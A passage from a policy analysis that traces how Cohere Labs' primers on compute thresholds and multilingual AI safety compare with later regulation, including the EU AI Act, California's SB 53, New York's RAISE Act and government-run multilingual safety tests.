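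Heim and Koessler discuss a dynamic threshold based on compute alone, for instance one tenth of the largest training run to date. Developers could plan for that if companies disclosed their totals, but it would still have the weakness Hooker identified. Estimates by the research group Epoch AI illustrate this, though some could be off by a factor of two or more. In mid-2025 the largest run on its list was xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 operations, so the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25. It would have covered Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra from 2023, at 5.0 × 10^25, but not Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a far more capable model from 2025, at 3.4 × 10^25.

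### The evidence since 2024

Fixed thresholds have come to cover more and more models. Epoch AI counted 33 models above 10^25 operations by mid-2025, up from a handful in mid-2024. It did not count modified versions and could not rule out another 22 models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected 165 by the end of 2028, including 81 above 10^26. This supports Hooker's prediction that policymakers would have to keep revising their thresholds.

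Meanwhile, capable models have come to need less compute to train. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about 15 months. A fixed compute threshold can thus catch too many models while missing important ones. However, a 2025 paper described in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* attributes most of the progress to a few methods that help more in larger training runs. If that is right, developers with little compute gain much less than average, and compute remains a better filter than the sixfold figure implies.

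The most direct evidence came in December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations. The 2023 American threshold would have missed them. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) notes that the totals include the later stages of training and calls the news bad for treaties that depend on monitoring compute. A commenter replied that the very strongest models may have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

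Anthropic responded by asking for a lower compute threshold. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models, and that the company had recommended 10^25 for large developers since June. He expected this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. Anthropic thus accepts Hooker's criticism of the fixed number but keeps Heim and Koessler's filter.

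Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the total. That advice is less sound now that developers have greatly improved models through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks it practises. The Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives figures from Kaplan's article for four OpenAI models. A lower loss means a model predicts text better, and a higher score on Anthropic's index means it is more capable.

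| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training but ended up 22 points apart. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had the best pre-training result of the four models but still scored lower than o1 and o3. A threshold based on pre-training compute would probably have treated GPT-4o and o3 as nearly the same. The EU's approach of counting compute from every stage of training is sounder, although it still can't account for what happens when people use the finished model.

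Kaplan was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had proposed limits based partly on pre-training loss. An employee of the testing organisation METR, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought this better than using compute alone, because loss reflects gains in efficiency. But loss can be manipulated too. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a company could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it is. Kaplan prefers to track several things together, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how far AI is speeding up AI research. This resembles the index Hooker proposed in 2024, but Kaplan wants to use it to decide how fast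 companies should advance. Anthropic still recommends a compute threshold for the law.

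## What policymakers took from the primers

Government advisers have cited Hooker's essay in at least two substantial reports on compute thresholds, and officials in several countries now share Cohere Labs' concern about multilingual AI safety. But the lab influenced policy only if its work changed a rule, and no public document seems to show that it did.

### Official citations

After vetoing an AI safety bill in September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California asked three scholars to help the state find a better approach. In the resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) advise lawmakers not to rely on training compute alone. They cite Hooker and two other sources for the point that compute predicts risk poorly because it leaves out how developers distribute a model and how people use it. They cite her again when they suggest that compute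 thresholds "may function best when used as an initial filter". This is closer to the position of Heim and Koessler, whom they also cite, than to Hooker's, because she wanted to replace the fixed threshold.

Bommasani and colleagues advise matching the measure to the purpose of the law. A government that wants to spare start-ups could exempt companies by headcount. If it fears cyberattacks, it could test how well models find software flaws, and if it fears disruption to society, it could count users. They also want officials to be able to change both the measure and the threshold. This resembles Hooker's idea of an index that regulators revise as their concerns change.

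The most detailed official discussion of Hooker's essay is largely a rebuttal. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, answers five of her objections. The Commission therefore received her criticism partly through her main opponent, Heim, who is one of the study's four authors.

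- **Small models can outperform large ones.** The EU can designate a model as risky on other grounds, so it need not lower the threshold to catch them.
- **The numbers are arbitrary.** Regulators should explain their reasoning and set the number to catch the 10 to 20 most advanced models.
- **Nobody has settled how to count.** Developers can estimate operations both from their hardware and from the model's design, and regulators can compare the results.
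- **Training compute misses gains from better data and methods.** Regulators should take such gains into account when they adjust the threshold.
- **Fixed numbers go out of date.** A dedicated body should review the threshold continuously.

The answer about better data and methods is the weakest. Elsewhere in the study, Erben and colleagues call lowering the threshold a last resort, because a lower number would also cover many older models. They exclude inference-time compute from the threshold because, they argue, it is used downstream of the developer. That argument fits poorly when the developer itself sells a model that reasons at length before answering.

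Their plan to cover the top 10 to 20 models resembles Hooker's annual quota, except that it selects models by compute. They considered a threshold that would move automatically with the largest known training run, but preferred continuous review because an automatic threshold would make planning harder, miss gains in efficiency, and tempt companies to time their disclosures. Their forecasts also support Hooker's complaint about fixed thresholds. Across three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, their estimates of how many models would have passed 10^25 operations ranged from 25 to 2,007.

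The Commission does not endorse the study's conclusions, but the study's editors report that the experts they recruited for it and five related studies also contributed to the Commission's 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models. Hooker's essay could therefore have influenced EU practice, but the evidence shows only that experts considered it.

The citations on languages are to the lab's research. The reference list of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), includes the lab's *Global MMLU* paper and Shen and colleagues' study of GPT-4. Governments commissioned the report series, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated members of its advisory panel, but independent experts decided what went into the report. A citation there is evidence of scientific standing but little evidence of government policy.

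### Newsom's veto

Newsom's argument for vetoing SB 1047 resembles the primer's argument about compute thresholds, but there is no documented connection between them. The bill covered models that cost at least $100 million and took 10^26 operations to train, according to Engadget's *Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI disasters*. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones it covered, or more so, and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied regardless of whether people used a system in high-risk settings or with sensitive data.

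Hooker had made much the same case less than three months earlier, but the veto shows only that Newsom agreed with her. He names neither her nor Cohere, and he had other reasons for caution, including that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

### What the threshold laws now say

| Rule | Compute threshold | Other tests | Can the number change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, revoked January 2025 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biology | None | Yes, by the Secretary of Commerce |
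| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Capability, reach and other criteria | Yes, by the Commission |
| California's SB 53, signed September 2025 | 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million for the strictest duties | Yes, by new legislation |

President Trump revoked the whole American order, including its reporting duties, and did not replace its threshold with a better one, so the revocation is not evidence for Hooker's argument.

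The EU's AI Act has much of the flexibility that Hooker wanted. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm to society, but the developer can contest this. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. It can consider the model's number of parameters, dataset size, energy use, test results and reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to models that these measures miss, and the Commission must update the threshold as technology changes. The EU adopted the Act weeks before Hooker's essay appeared, so these provisions can't be a response to it.

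The remaining work is to make the other criteria usable. One of the six studies the European Commission (2025) released that October, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model. Its rationale fits one of Hooker's themes, that a biased model can do more harm if many people depend on it, whatever its capability.

The documents come closest to showing a chain of influence in California. Bommasani and colleagues cited Hooker's essay, and legislators wrote SB 53 to carry out the group's recommendations. But the legislature did not adopt Hooker's main proposal. The law keeps a fixed threshold for training compute and adds a revenue test, although Bommasani and colleagues had warned against thresholds based on company size. Their example was DeepSeek, a small Chinese developer whose models had become highly influential.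 Under SB 53, a developer with revenue below $500 million avoids the strictest duties however capable its model is. The law's duties for frontier models also do not cover models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, which include most of the Claude models released in 2026, according to Anthropic's disclosure that December.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025, as reported in Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Like California's, the law combines a threshold of 10^26 operations with a test of the developer's size.

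### Tests and commitments on languages

Governments have done more work on multilingual AI safety since the lab published its first primer, mostly by running tests. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) describes one from late 2024, when Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority brought together over 350 participants from nine Asian countries to look for biased stereotypes in models' answers in regional languages. They elicited more than 1,000. The lab recommends this kind of local testing.

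Singapore's AI Safety Institute then led a joint test with institutes and government offices from Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering five categories of harm into ten languages. People and an AI model graded the answers, and the human judgement counted when they disagreed.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports the results, which are milder than the 2024 evidence in the primers. Safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English. Protection was weakest against deliberate attempts to bypass a model's rules and strongest against intellectual property violations. The automated grader differed most from human experts in Japanese and Telugu. A government that relied only on automated grading could therefore misjudge safety in the languages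 it set out to check.

*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) also found a small average gap in safety between English and other languages. It tested 14 models on 670 English prompts and on a full set of 2,680 prompts in four languages, including English. Two models scored a perfect 1.00 on both. The other 12 scored an average of 0.03 lower on the full set. Since English makes up a quarter of that set, their average drop outside English was about 0.04. Some models did much worse outside English. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 on the full set, which implies about 0.49 in the other three languages. Two DeepSeek models were slightly safer on the full set. Officials still have reason to test languages separately, but they should not assume that every current model has the large gap found in GPT-4.

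The political commitments are weaker than the tests. At India's AI summit in February 2026, signatories of the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments recognised the need to improve multilingual capabilities and develop evaluations for under-represented languages, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Recognising this need commits them to less than publishing which languages a model supports and how safe it is in each.

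The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, gave governments another chance to act on multilingual AI. Shortly before it, the former Swiss diplomat Schlaepfer (2026) argued in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Should Tackle the AI Language Gap* that delegates should treat multilingual AI as a matter of national interest as well as fairness. Like the lab, Schlaepfer asks for more datasets and more compute for multilingual research, but proposes tougher methods. Schlaepfer suggests that governments could make investment in local languages a condition of public contracts, and that archives and broadcasters could offer developers their data in return for better and safer models. The article shows that the lab's concerns had reached the debate around the UN, though it is an opinion piece and not a UN decision.

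The most practical guidance comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. It recommends that developers report results separately for each language and type of harm, and report how much the human graders disagreed. It also recommends that native speakers with expertise in the relevant danger write and grade the tests, and that developers check an automated grader in each language before relying on it. Anthropic's single combined safety score for seven languages falls short of the recommendation to report each language separately.

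The forum also suggests where to start, which the primers left open. It recommends full testing for a group of priority languages, basic testing for others, and a minimum level of safety plus targeted research for low-resource ones. Developers would choose the priority languages by number of speakers, variety of scripts and language families, available resources, and the presence of people likely to misuse a model.

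The forum concentrates on weapons and serious cyberattacks, while the primers give more attention to toxic and culturally specific harms. The forum also wants developers to keep the most dangerous test questions private, whereas the lab asks for open test sets. Each policy makes sense for different material, because a public collection of regional slurs can help a small team build a filter, but one of detailed questions about weapons could help an attacker.

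### How the lab's requests fared

The lab's request for a standard way to count operations has made the most progress. Under the EU's law, the total should include pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material written by a model). California also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The Commission's 2025 guidelines let developers estimate the total from their hardware or the model's design, provided they expect the estimate to be accurate to within 30 percent.

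The details remain in dispute. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data, because a developer may produce 100 answers to keep one and may reuse it for several models. They also note that the two ways of estimating compute can give results that differ by a factor of two. For the same model, one could give 7 × 10^24 operations, below the European threshold, and the other 1.4 × 10^25, above it.

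No government in the table has adopted Hooker's dynamic threshold. The numbers change only when officials decide to revise them, which is slower than an automatic rule but gives developers more warning.

Governments have offered researchers some computing power, but little of it specifically for work on languages. SB 53 created a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. Legislators had already included CalCompute in SB 1047 months before the lab's first primer, so the idea did not come from the primers.

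Disclosure of language coverage remains largely voluntary, and Schlaepfer was still asking for it in July 2026. Schlaepfer also wrote that market forces had not produced the investment that low-resource languages need. That investment may not always have to be large. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* cites a study in which 900 prompts, half of them requiring local knowledge, cut successful attacks on a model's safeguards by more than half. A modest public grant could pay for a dataset of that size in many languages.

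### Other explanations for the agreement

Hooker was one of many critics of compute thresholds. Bommasani published an essay on how to divide models into regulatory tiers in 2023, well before becoming a lead writer of the California report. The report cites that essay alongside Hooker's, as well as a 2024 submission in which Bommasani and other experts rejected any single threshold for all AI systems. The working group behind the report also received over 60 responses to its draft. Respondents had varying opinions on compute thresholds, but everyone who discussed them acknowledged significant flaws. Even supporters such as Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, in *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, wanted lawmakers to combine compute with other tools, such as capability tests and exemptions.

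Events also supported the critics' case, and an adviser could have reached the same view by following the news. DeepSeek's efficient models gave both the California and the European advisers a recent example of a developer achieving more with less compute. The final California report criticized relying on compute alone more strongly than the draft had, and added distillation and efficiency gains to its reasons.

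The agreement on languages also has older sources. *All Languages Matter* reported the safety gap in October 2023, eight months before the lab's first primer, and Shen and colleagues published their results in January 2024. The Frontier Model Forum cites both papers in its brief but does not mention Cohere.

The lab's tests may have had more practical effect than its policy advice. A developer that publishes Global-MMLU results for each language, or even just an average, as Anthropic did, is doing part of what the primers asked for, even where no law requires it.
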